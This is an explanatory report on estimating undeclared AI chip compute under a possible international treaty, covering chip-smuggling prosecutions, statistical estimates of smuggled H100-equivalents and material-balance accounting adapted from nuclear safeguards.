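# Estimating hidden AI compute under imperfect verification

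## What hidden compute is and why it has to be estimated

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, which companies buy in bulk and connect in data centres. Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how much of this capacity anyone may use for a single AI system. No such agreement is in force, but the parties to one would need a verification regime, made up of the declarations, inspections, sensors and intelligence that each side uses to check that the others comply. Hidden compute is the capacity that such a regime misses. Nobody can count it directly, so its size has to be estimated.

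The drafters of these proposals would rather limit dangerous abilities than chips. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Their treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which can at least be measured. Chips are also hard to make in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them.

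Training a large model takes many chips working together, so the proposals also limit clusters, meaning groups of connected chips. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if fast links join them, or if they share a workload over a network. The draft treaty would cover any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. By comparison, the largest data centre in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had capacity equivalent to 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

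### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much, so compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the compute of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Older chips count as less than one H100e each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the roughly 198,000 Nvidia A100s that China bought before US export controls began at only about 62,000 H100e.

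Scher and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the H100's 16-bit rate of 990 trillion operations per second. The two measures give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and different results for other chips. Both use the manufacturer's rated peak speed and ignore memory and networking, which also affect how fast a model trains. Epoch AI cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips in particular may not reflect their performance in practice.

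### Three kinds of hidden compute

Some hidden compute would be chips that a party never declared. Under the draft treaty, each party has 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register. A cheating party could leave a site off the register, and an honest one could fail to find all the clusters within its borders. It could also be hard to tell a large stock from many small ones. The draft leaves groups below 16 H100e unmonitored, and forbids owners to split a cluster or rotate chips among sites to stay under that threshold.

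Other chips would be recorded by the regime and then diverted, meaning moved from their approved buyer or place to a forbidden one. Diversion can happen on the way from the factory, in transit between two declared sites, or at the end of a chip's life, when an owner reports working hardware as scrap. Scher and colleagues try to close these routes by requiring 14 days' notice of every transfer and by treating broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

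In the remaining kind of hidden compute, the chips stay at their registered locations, but the owner misreports the work they do, for instance by training a new model while claiming to serve an old one to customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from finding hidden sites, since inspectors already know where the chips are and need to account for what they have been doing. The two problems also require different tools, because satellite images are little help in checking what chips are used for, and a power meter inside a declared building is no help in finding an undeclared one.

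Koopmanschap and Barten use slightly different categories: existing chips outside the regime, newly made chips that might slip past it, and violations inside monitored facilities. They judge the existing chips to be the hardest problem. Production of new chips can be monitored at a handful of factories, and inspectors can switch off a monitored facility as a last resort, but neither measure works on a cluster that nobody knows about.

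### How much compute there is

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative world sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were in operation by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The sales figure is more relevant to hidden compute, because chips can also go missing before they are installed.

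The total has since grown considerably. In May 2026, Epoch AI thought spending plans suggested that capacity would double or triple over the year, which would bring the total to 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026. Shipments are consistent with an increase of that size. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom delivered about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or a tenth of everything sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. The shares below all refer to the end of 2025, the latest date with a detailed breakdown of the stock.

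Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies then owned just over 5% of the world total, or about 1.1 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten, who draw on the same data, write of 20.2 million "chips" in the world and 1.12 million in China, but these numbers match Epoch AI's H100e totals and only make sense as H100e, not as counts of physical chips.

The 5% covers purchases through official channels, including Huawei's domestic chips. It excludes smuggled hardware, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e, and capacity that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk included both and estimated about 2.7 million H100e. A second analyst there added up the workloads that Chinese AI companies and users appear to run and got 2.8 million, but warned that the two methods could be wrong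 in ways that happen to cancel. Published figures for "China's compute" therefore differ by a factor of more than two, and much of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

### The limits in draft agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four proposals: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Thresholds for training runs are given in total operations (FLOP), and thresholds for hardware in operations per second (FLOP/s). The H100e figures in brackets are converted at the H100's 16-bit rate.

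| Proposal | Training run banned above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above | Hardware speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100e | no limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100e) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) |
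| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) |

The bans on training runs have thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists a figure, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 would allow another run of that size, whereas a ban at 10^24 would prohibit even a run the size of the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24.

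How much hidden compute matters depends almost entirely on which of these limits applies. Suppose a hidden cluster runs for 100 days at half its peak speed, the rate of use that Scher and colleagues assume when they cost training runs. Each H100 then performs

990 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.5 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^21 operations.

Reaching 10^27 in that time takes about 234,000 H100e, a fifth of all the compute that Chinese companies had officially bought by the end of 2025. Reaching 10^24 takes 234 H100e, or about one part in 85,000 of the world stock. These would cost a little over $7 million at the price Scher and colleagues quote. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can no longer reliably find a site below roughly 10,000 H100e, which is far more than 234.

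An estimate accurate to within 100,000 H100e would therefore be quite useful under the looser limit and nearly useless under the stricter one. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that old chips remain a concern even though they will soon be a small fraction of the total, because what a cheater can do depends on the absolute number of chips.

Better algorithms put downward pressure on the limits. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued under an agreement, a model of the same ability as the one in the example would need 78 H100e after one year and 26 after two, instead of 234. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Baker and colleagues study verification only for uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes projects this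 small.

### Detection probability, false alarms and intervals

Detection probability is the chance that a regime finds a given violation within a stated time. The time matters because a cluster of 10,000 H100e at half speed passes 10^24 operations in a little over two days, so a regime that is certain to find it within a year could still find it too late to stop the run. The chances of detection in different months may also be related. A site that escapes notice in January because it sits under a factory will probably escape notice in February for the same reason. If a regime has a 10% chance of finding such a site in any given month, its chance of finding it within a year is therefore lower than the 72% or so it would be if the months were independent.

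A false alarm is a signal of cheating when there was none. Because violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even when a test is fairly good. Imagine 1,000 suspicious buildings, one of which holds a hidden cluster, and a test that flags a real cluster 90% of the time and an innocent building 2% of the time. The test will flag about 20 innocent buildings, so an alarm has only about a 4% chance of being right. If inspectors demanded stronger evidence before acting, they would spare more innocent owners but miss more real clusters. A record of mistaken accusations would also make it harder to get inspections approved. Under the draft treaty, challenge inspections, which are inspections on suspicion, need approval by consensus from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

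Estimates of quantity carry a different sort of uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a probability interval. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Google's own TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. It runs a model many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time, and reports the range left after dropping the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results. The interval reflects only the uncertainties the modellers included, so it does not account for a misleading source or a channel they overlooked.

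That interval is 1.4 million H100e wide, which is more than China's entire official stock, even though it covers one family of chips at one company that is not trying to hide them. Estimating hidden compute by subtracting the chips that can be located from the chips that factories made means subtracting one large number from another, each with a margin of error like this one. Some of the errors will cancel, since a mistake about total production affects both numbers, but the remaining error could easily exceed the amount of hidden compute.

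### Export controls as a partial stand-in

With no treaty to study, most of the evidence on hidden compute comes from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The comparison is useful but quite loose, because China is not a party to these controls, has declared no chips to a verification regime, and is not bound by any treaty to let inspectors into its data centres. Under the draft treaty, China would have to register each cluster by location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. Baker and colleagues note that under a treaty, refusing to cooperate can also count as a sign of guilt. The same inference doesn't work for export controls, because China never promised to cooperate with them.

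Export controls also differ from the treaty proposals in that they restrict who receives a chip, not how it is used. According to Epoch AI, selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, and US rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A treaty would have to count that rented capacity, as well as Huawei's chips and everything in the United States, none of which is contraband today. The export rules have also changed repeatedly, with a tightening in October 2023 and a new licence requirement for the popular H20 chip in April 2025, so the incentive to smuggle has kept changing too.

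It is unclear which way all this biases the evidence. Declarations and inspections should make hidden chips easier to find under a treaty than they are now. But much of what is known about smuggling comes from brokers who have to be visible to attract buyers, and a covert state project would not need to advertise.

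## Estimates of smuggled chips from court cases and the black market

The largest chip-smuggling case that US prosecutors had brought by spring 2026 concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the press release announcing the case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang directed a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, then repackaged servers and sent them to buyers in China without the required US licence.

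Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and names the Chinese company Alibaba as one of the final customers. According to Quartz, US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and denies ever using banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

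The scheme continued despite several checks. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and used them in a company audit in August 2025 to stand in for servers already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing replicas and their serial-number labels. An inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers might have found nothing wrong.

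The March announcement does not explain what prompted the investigation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that it had been going on for over a year, so it must have started by December 2025. Prosecutors date the first purchases to 2024 without naming a month, and they filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, between 14 and 27 months later. The only shipments they value separately, at least $510 million worth of servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, took place about ten months before the indictment.

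Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive, and Supermicro is not a defendant. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes him as a go-between who used his own companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and for customers in China. Sun has admitted to taking part in the scheme, but no court has yet tested how much hardware it moved.

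### From alleged cases to a total

The estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e starts from cases like this one. Epoch AI compiled twelve alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and investigative journalism and leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
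| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Three smaller cases | 466 | 147 |
| Total (from rounded figures) | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the total, and both estimates are indirect. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the number of chips the company imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. For Supermicro, Epoch AI converts the prosecutors' figure of $2.5 billion into H100e by assuming that half the chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model. The table implies that one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e and costs about $37,000, compared with $25,000 for an H100. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy 100,000 H100e if every chip were an H100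 and nearly 170,000 if every chip were a B200.

It is also unclear how much of the $2.5 billion went to China. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million was diverted in spring 2025, which corresponds to only about 29,000 H100e at the same rate. But they also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to use the servers it was buying and that "most" of them went to China, which Epoch AI takes to mean at least half.

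To get from the list to a total, Epoch AI makes two adjustments. It first discounts the list for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that about 80% of what has been alleged is accurate, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. It then divides by the surfaced share, the fraction of all smuggled compute that prosecutors or journalists have brought to light, for which it assumes a median of about 25%. Using only these central values gives

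282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

The published median for this side of the model is much lower, at about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the difference comes from further discounts on individual cases. Epoch AI's simulations vary the value of the diverted Supermicro servers between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, and the number of diverted Megaspeed chips between zero and 50,000. Setting both to the middle of their ranges reduces the list's total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e and the result to about 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases could explain some of the remaining difference.

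The rest may come from the surfaced share. Epoch AI gives its 90% interval as 10% to 80% in the main text, but as 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%, in a footnote. If the distribution is lognormal, like the one Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. An upper end of 60% gives 24.5%, which matches the stated median, while 80% gives 28.3%. However, the published result fits 80% better, since dividing by 28.3% lowers the 610,000 to about 540,000. It is unclear from the description which upper end the simulation used.

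The answer has little effect on the median but quite a large effect on the low end. The next table repeats the rough calculation for several assumed shares of smuggled chips that have surfaced, with and without the disputed Megaspeed chips.

| Surfaced share | All cases (H100e) | Without Megaspeed (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,260,000 | 1,370,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 550,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 230,000 |
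| 80% | 280,000 | 170,000 |

Dropping Megaspeed cuts every total by about 40%. Raising the assumed surfaced share from 10% to 80% cuts the total by a factor of eight, so the result depends much more on that assumption than on the details of any case. A few large discoveries also dominate the list. The ten smaller cases alone would give a total of only about 96,000 H100e at a surfaced share of 25%.

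Nine of the twelve listed cases also involve more than 234 H100e, enough to exceed the strictest draft treaty's training limit in 100 days.

### Where the surfaced share comes from

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled AI chips comes to light. Epoch AI bases its assumption partly on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also argues that finding a smuggling scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender can expose earlier deals. The Supermicro case seems to fit this argument, as one indictment revealed purchases going back to 2024.

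The comparison has a weakness, though. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to find out how much its ordinary checks miss, but no one can draw a random sample of smuggled chips to check the 25%.

There are some reasons to expect a lower share. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe how few people enforce the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024 and a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit what the bureau can investigate inside China.

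Smuggling cases take time to reach court, so the share that has surfaced is also lower for recent shipments. If other large schemes take as long to reach court as Supermicro's did, many of those active in 2025 would not yet have surfaced when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but applies the same share to the whole list.

But large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. The 2,400-chip order handled by the broker "William" was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. If larger schemes are more likely to be discovered, dividing the two largest cases by the same 25% as everything else overstates the total. At 25%, the crude sum implies about 680,000 undiscovered H100e, equivalent to nearly five more schemes the size of Supermicro's. The missing compute could instead have moved in many small deals, but the evidence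 for that has to come from the sellers.

### Counting sellers in China

Sellers of controlled chips can advertise quite openly in China, so researchers can estimate the market's size by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year.

Grunewald and Fist base their estimate of the number of sellers on a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found more than 70 distributors advertising controlled Nvidia chips and made direct contact with 25 of them. They use a 90% interval of 38 to 150 to allow for fake sellers, sellers with several shopfronts and sellers who don't advertise. In August 2024, the *New York Times* similarly counted nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

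Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives about 100,000 chips. They treat this as evidence that a market exists, not as a measure of its size, because some listings are probably fake and the largest deals are unlikely to appear online.

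Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. News reports suggest an average of about 200 chips a year, but they also describe single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Grunewald and Fist use a range from 17 chips a month, about the reported average, to 1,000 a month. If the numbers of sellers and sales are both lognormal, their medians are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. At 200 chips each, the same 75 sellers would have sold only 15,000. Most of the estimate therefore depends on how often sellers make big deals, which journalists are more likely to hear about than small ones.

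This count of sellers is the main part of Grunewald and Fist's model, but they also consider a second route, in which real cloud companies order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year directly from manufacturers and pass on 40% to 99% of them. They give a 75% chance that only the first route was in major use in 2024, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. Their overall median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

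The cases that have surfaced since then look more like the second route. Company-1 bought directly from a server maker and allegedly used false leases to show that it had enough data-centre space, while Megaspeed is a cloud company. Together they make up most of Epoch AI's list. This suggests that counting small sellers can miss the largest channel, though it doesn't show that the CNAS weights were wrong for 2024, since much of the alleged activity took place in 2025. Grunewald and Fist, who also produced the CNAS estimate, had made a forecast in 2023 that was far too low. They gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later median.

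### Epoch AI's resale model

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its second estimate. For the number of sellers, it uses the CNAS range for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters were counting them. It also keeps the CNAS range for sales, which comes to between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but raises the top end for April to July 2025. The H20 licence requirement was in force during those months, and the *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that.

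The other change is in how sellers differ from one another. Drawing one average from the range and applying it to all 75 sellers gives a very wide distribution, because the sellers are all large or small together. Drawing separately for each seller gives a very narrow one, because high and low draws tend to cancel out. Epoch AI uses an approach between these two, in which sellers share good and bad years but also vary individually.

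This choice affects the median as well as the interval. With one shared draw, the median for 2024 is the 118,000 chips calculated above. With separate draws, some of the 75 sellers will almost certainly be very large, and the total will be close to 75 times the mean per seller. A few large sellers pull that mean up to about 2,700 chips a year, so the total is about 200,000. Two modellers with the same evidence could therefore differ by 70% because they treat variation among sellers differently.

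Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of using the open market, so Epoch AI scales up its estimate to include them. It assumes that 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval: 57% to 96%) pass through sellers whom reporters could find, because all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Epoch AI also notes that journalists have more trouble finding schemes that stay inside one company, so such schemes would be rare among known cases even if they were common.

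The resale estimate comes to about 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Prices are another clue to the size of the market, since a plentiful supply of smuggled chips should keep prices down. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither model uses price to estimate quantity.

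### Blending the two estimates

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the diversion and resale estimates should in theory agree. Epoch AI combines them by taking a random draw from each and averaging the two, weighting diversion more heavily because those cases are better documented. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

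The blend is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because averaging draws from the two distributions pulls the blend's median towards their means. Both distributions have long upper tails, so their means are well above their medians. If both are lognormal, the means are about 660,000 and 890,000.

Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one estimate is often paired with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is reasonable if the two estimates have unrelated errors, but they share several sources. Five cases, including "Mike", "William" and Leslie Zhou, appear in both lists of evidence. The *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products in its report on the spring of 2025, when prosecutors allege that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China. Those servers would amount to about two thirds of the roughly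 44,000 H100e that Epoch AI derives from the newspaper's figure, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how much the two overlap.

The lower end of the blended estimate, 290,000 H100e, deserves particular caution because it is higher than the lower end of either estimate that went into it. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled, but the diversion estimate alone, if lognormal, implies about a one in five chance that the total was below 300,000.

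### How far the published estimates are independent

Another estimate, by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, is 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It projects 2025 volumes from the CNAS figure for 2024. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
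| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

A little over half of the gap between the two totals comes from the number of chips, and the rest comes from assumptions about the mix of models. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or similar models, against about 67% in the CNAS estimate, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, it assumes a larger share of B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the *Financial Times* described the B200 as widely available and the Supermicro indictment names it.

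The median of each of the three estimates lies within the intervals of the other two, but this is only weak confirmation because all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from the summer of 2024. ChinaTalk builds on the CNAS result, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. If the *Wall Street Journal*'s 70 distributors were mostly middlemen offering the same stock, all three estimates would be too high. Only Epoch AI's diversion estimate draws most of its numbers from elsewhere, and it depends on a borrowed figure for the share of smuggling that has surfaced.

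ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 also looks too narrow. Its upper end is about three times its lower end, whereas the upper end of the CNAS interval for 2024 is about 45 times its lower end. ChinaTalk's estimate is a projection from the CNAS estimate, so it should be at least as uncertain.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has disputed reports of large-scale smuggling without offering its own estimate. In December 2025 it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. After the Supermicro charges, it instead called unlawful diversion "a losing proposition" and described strict compliance as a priority, as quoted in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). Grunewald and Fist record an earlier argument by Nvidia that illicit trade would burden its business rather than benefit it.

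Nvidia's more specific objection concerns a second case from March 2026, in which prosecutors accused three people of planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says that the accused never received any of its chips and that the case shows its customer checks work. Not every indictment is evidence of smuggled compute, but this objection does not undermine Epoch AI's list, which leaves out attempts known to have failed.

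It is harder to argue that the checks work in general. Sun has admitted to helping divert servers that got past Supermicro's own compliance staff. According to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026), Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told a House committee that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or clear ownership had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer. Nvidia has also said it cannot see where hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels, according to Patel. If that is right, Nvidia is poorly placed to say that little smuggling takes place.

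### Cases since April 2026

More cases have come to light since Epoch AI published its estimate. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over forged documents that allegedly covered up exports of AI servers to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that they include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. Around the start of October, as Constantin notes, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. At the prices in Epoch AI's table, that would be 12,000 to 20,000 H100e, which would make it the third-largest case on the list. By December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) had compared five US prosecutions. Their records mention an inspection involving 2,107 servers, which would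 hold about 17,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

The December charges against Shao connect the two largest cases. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with different suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice now alleges that Shao worked with the Supermicro defendants to obtain servers for Megaspeed and its customers. If so, Megaspeed's missing chips are more likely to have gone to China, and halving that case's estimate may be too large a discount. Some servers could also be counted under both names. If the overlap were complete, the list's total would fall to 171,000 H100e, the same as if Megaspeed were left out. Shao's orders could instead be additional servers that neither entry includes.

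Adding the new cases to the list and repeating the same calculation would risk counting some chips twice. A case about shipments from 2024 or 2025 may reveal chips that the April estimate had already counted as undiscovered. To the extent that it does, the surfaced share should rise and the total should stay the same. With an 80% accuracy discount and the surfaced share left at 25%, the calculation would instead raise the total by 3.2 H100e for every H100e added to the list.

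## Accounting for chips through trade and production records

Prosecutors and reporters can count only the smuggled chips that somebody noticed. Another approach is to add up the chips that should exist, subtract those that can be found, and try to explain the difference. Nuclear inspectors have long used this method, called a material balance, to check that countries do not divert plutonium or enriched uranium to weapons.

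### How nuclear inspectors use a material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, divides each country's facilities into areas and checks a balance for each one. The amount of material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 117 kg, leaving 3 kg unaccounted for. The gap could come from theft, but also from inexact scales and samples or plutonium stuck to the pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the combined measurement errors. If those errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 1.645 standard errors will go off at an honest plant 5% of the time. A real loss must be twice that threshold, or 3.29 standard errors, to trigger the alarm 95% of the time.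 With a standard error of 2 kg, the missing 3 kg would not trigger the alarm, and a theft would have to reach about 6.6 kg to have a 95% chance of detection.

The method works less well at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, or enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras and seals. Still, accounting has sometimes exposed cheating, as in North Korea in 1992.

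### The same balance for chips

A balance for AI chips, measured in H100e, would be

opening stock + newly made chips + arrivals − departures − destroyed chips − chips located at the end.

Chip imports and exports cancel out worldwide, but they greatly affect the count for a single country. The trade figures have to come from customs records or the companies that ship the chips.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could in principle count the chips at a declared site exactly. Most of the error would come from chips that nobody registered at the start, chips wrongly reported as destroyed, or labels attached to the wrong hardware, as in the warehouses of replicas in the Supermicro case.

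The suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a balance of this kind. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The company had no opening stock and no recorded departures, so about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, although some could have been in storage or on their way to a site.

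Serial numbers can also show where a chip left the legal supply chain. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte checked the serial numbers of servers with banned Nvidia chips that were reportedly in Shanghai. The numbers matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports. Gigabyte did not know how the servers had reached Shanghai, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte could only make this check because somebody had already found the servers. Under a treaty with a chip register, inspectors could instead visit the Malaysian customer and look for the serial numbers that should be there.

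### Tracing the world's chips to their owners

Epoch AI's ownership data is the closest thing to a world balance of AI chips. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million (78%) as traced to a particular company. They divide the remaining 4.5 million into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners.

Epoch AI infers Chinese customers' total chip purchases from Nvidia's sales of chips designed for the Chinese market, Nvidia's earlier A100 sales, and Huawei's output. The total is approximate, and Epoch AI does not divide it among the customers.

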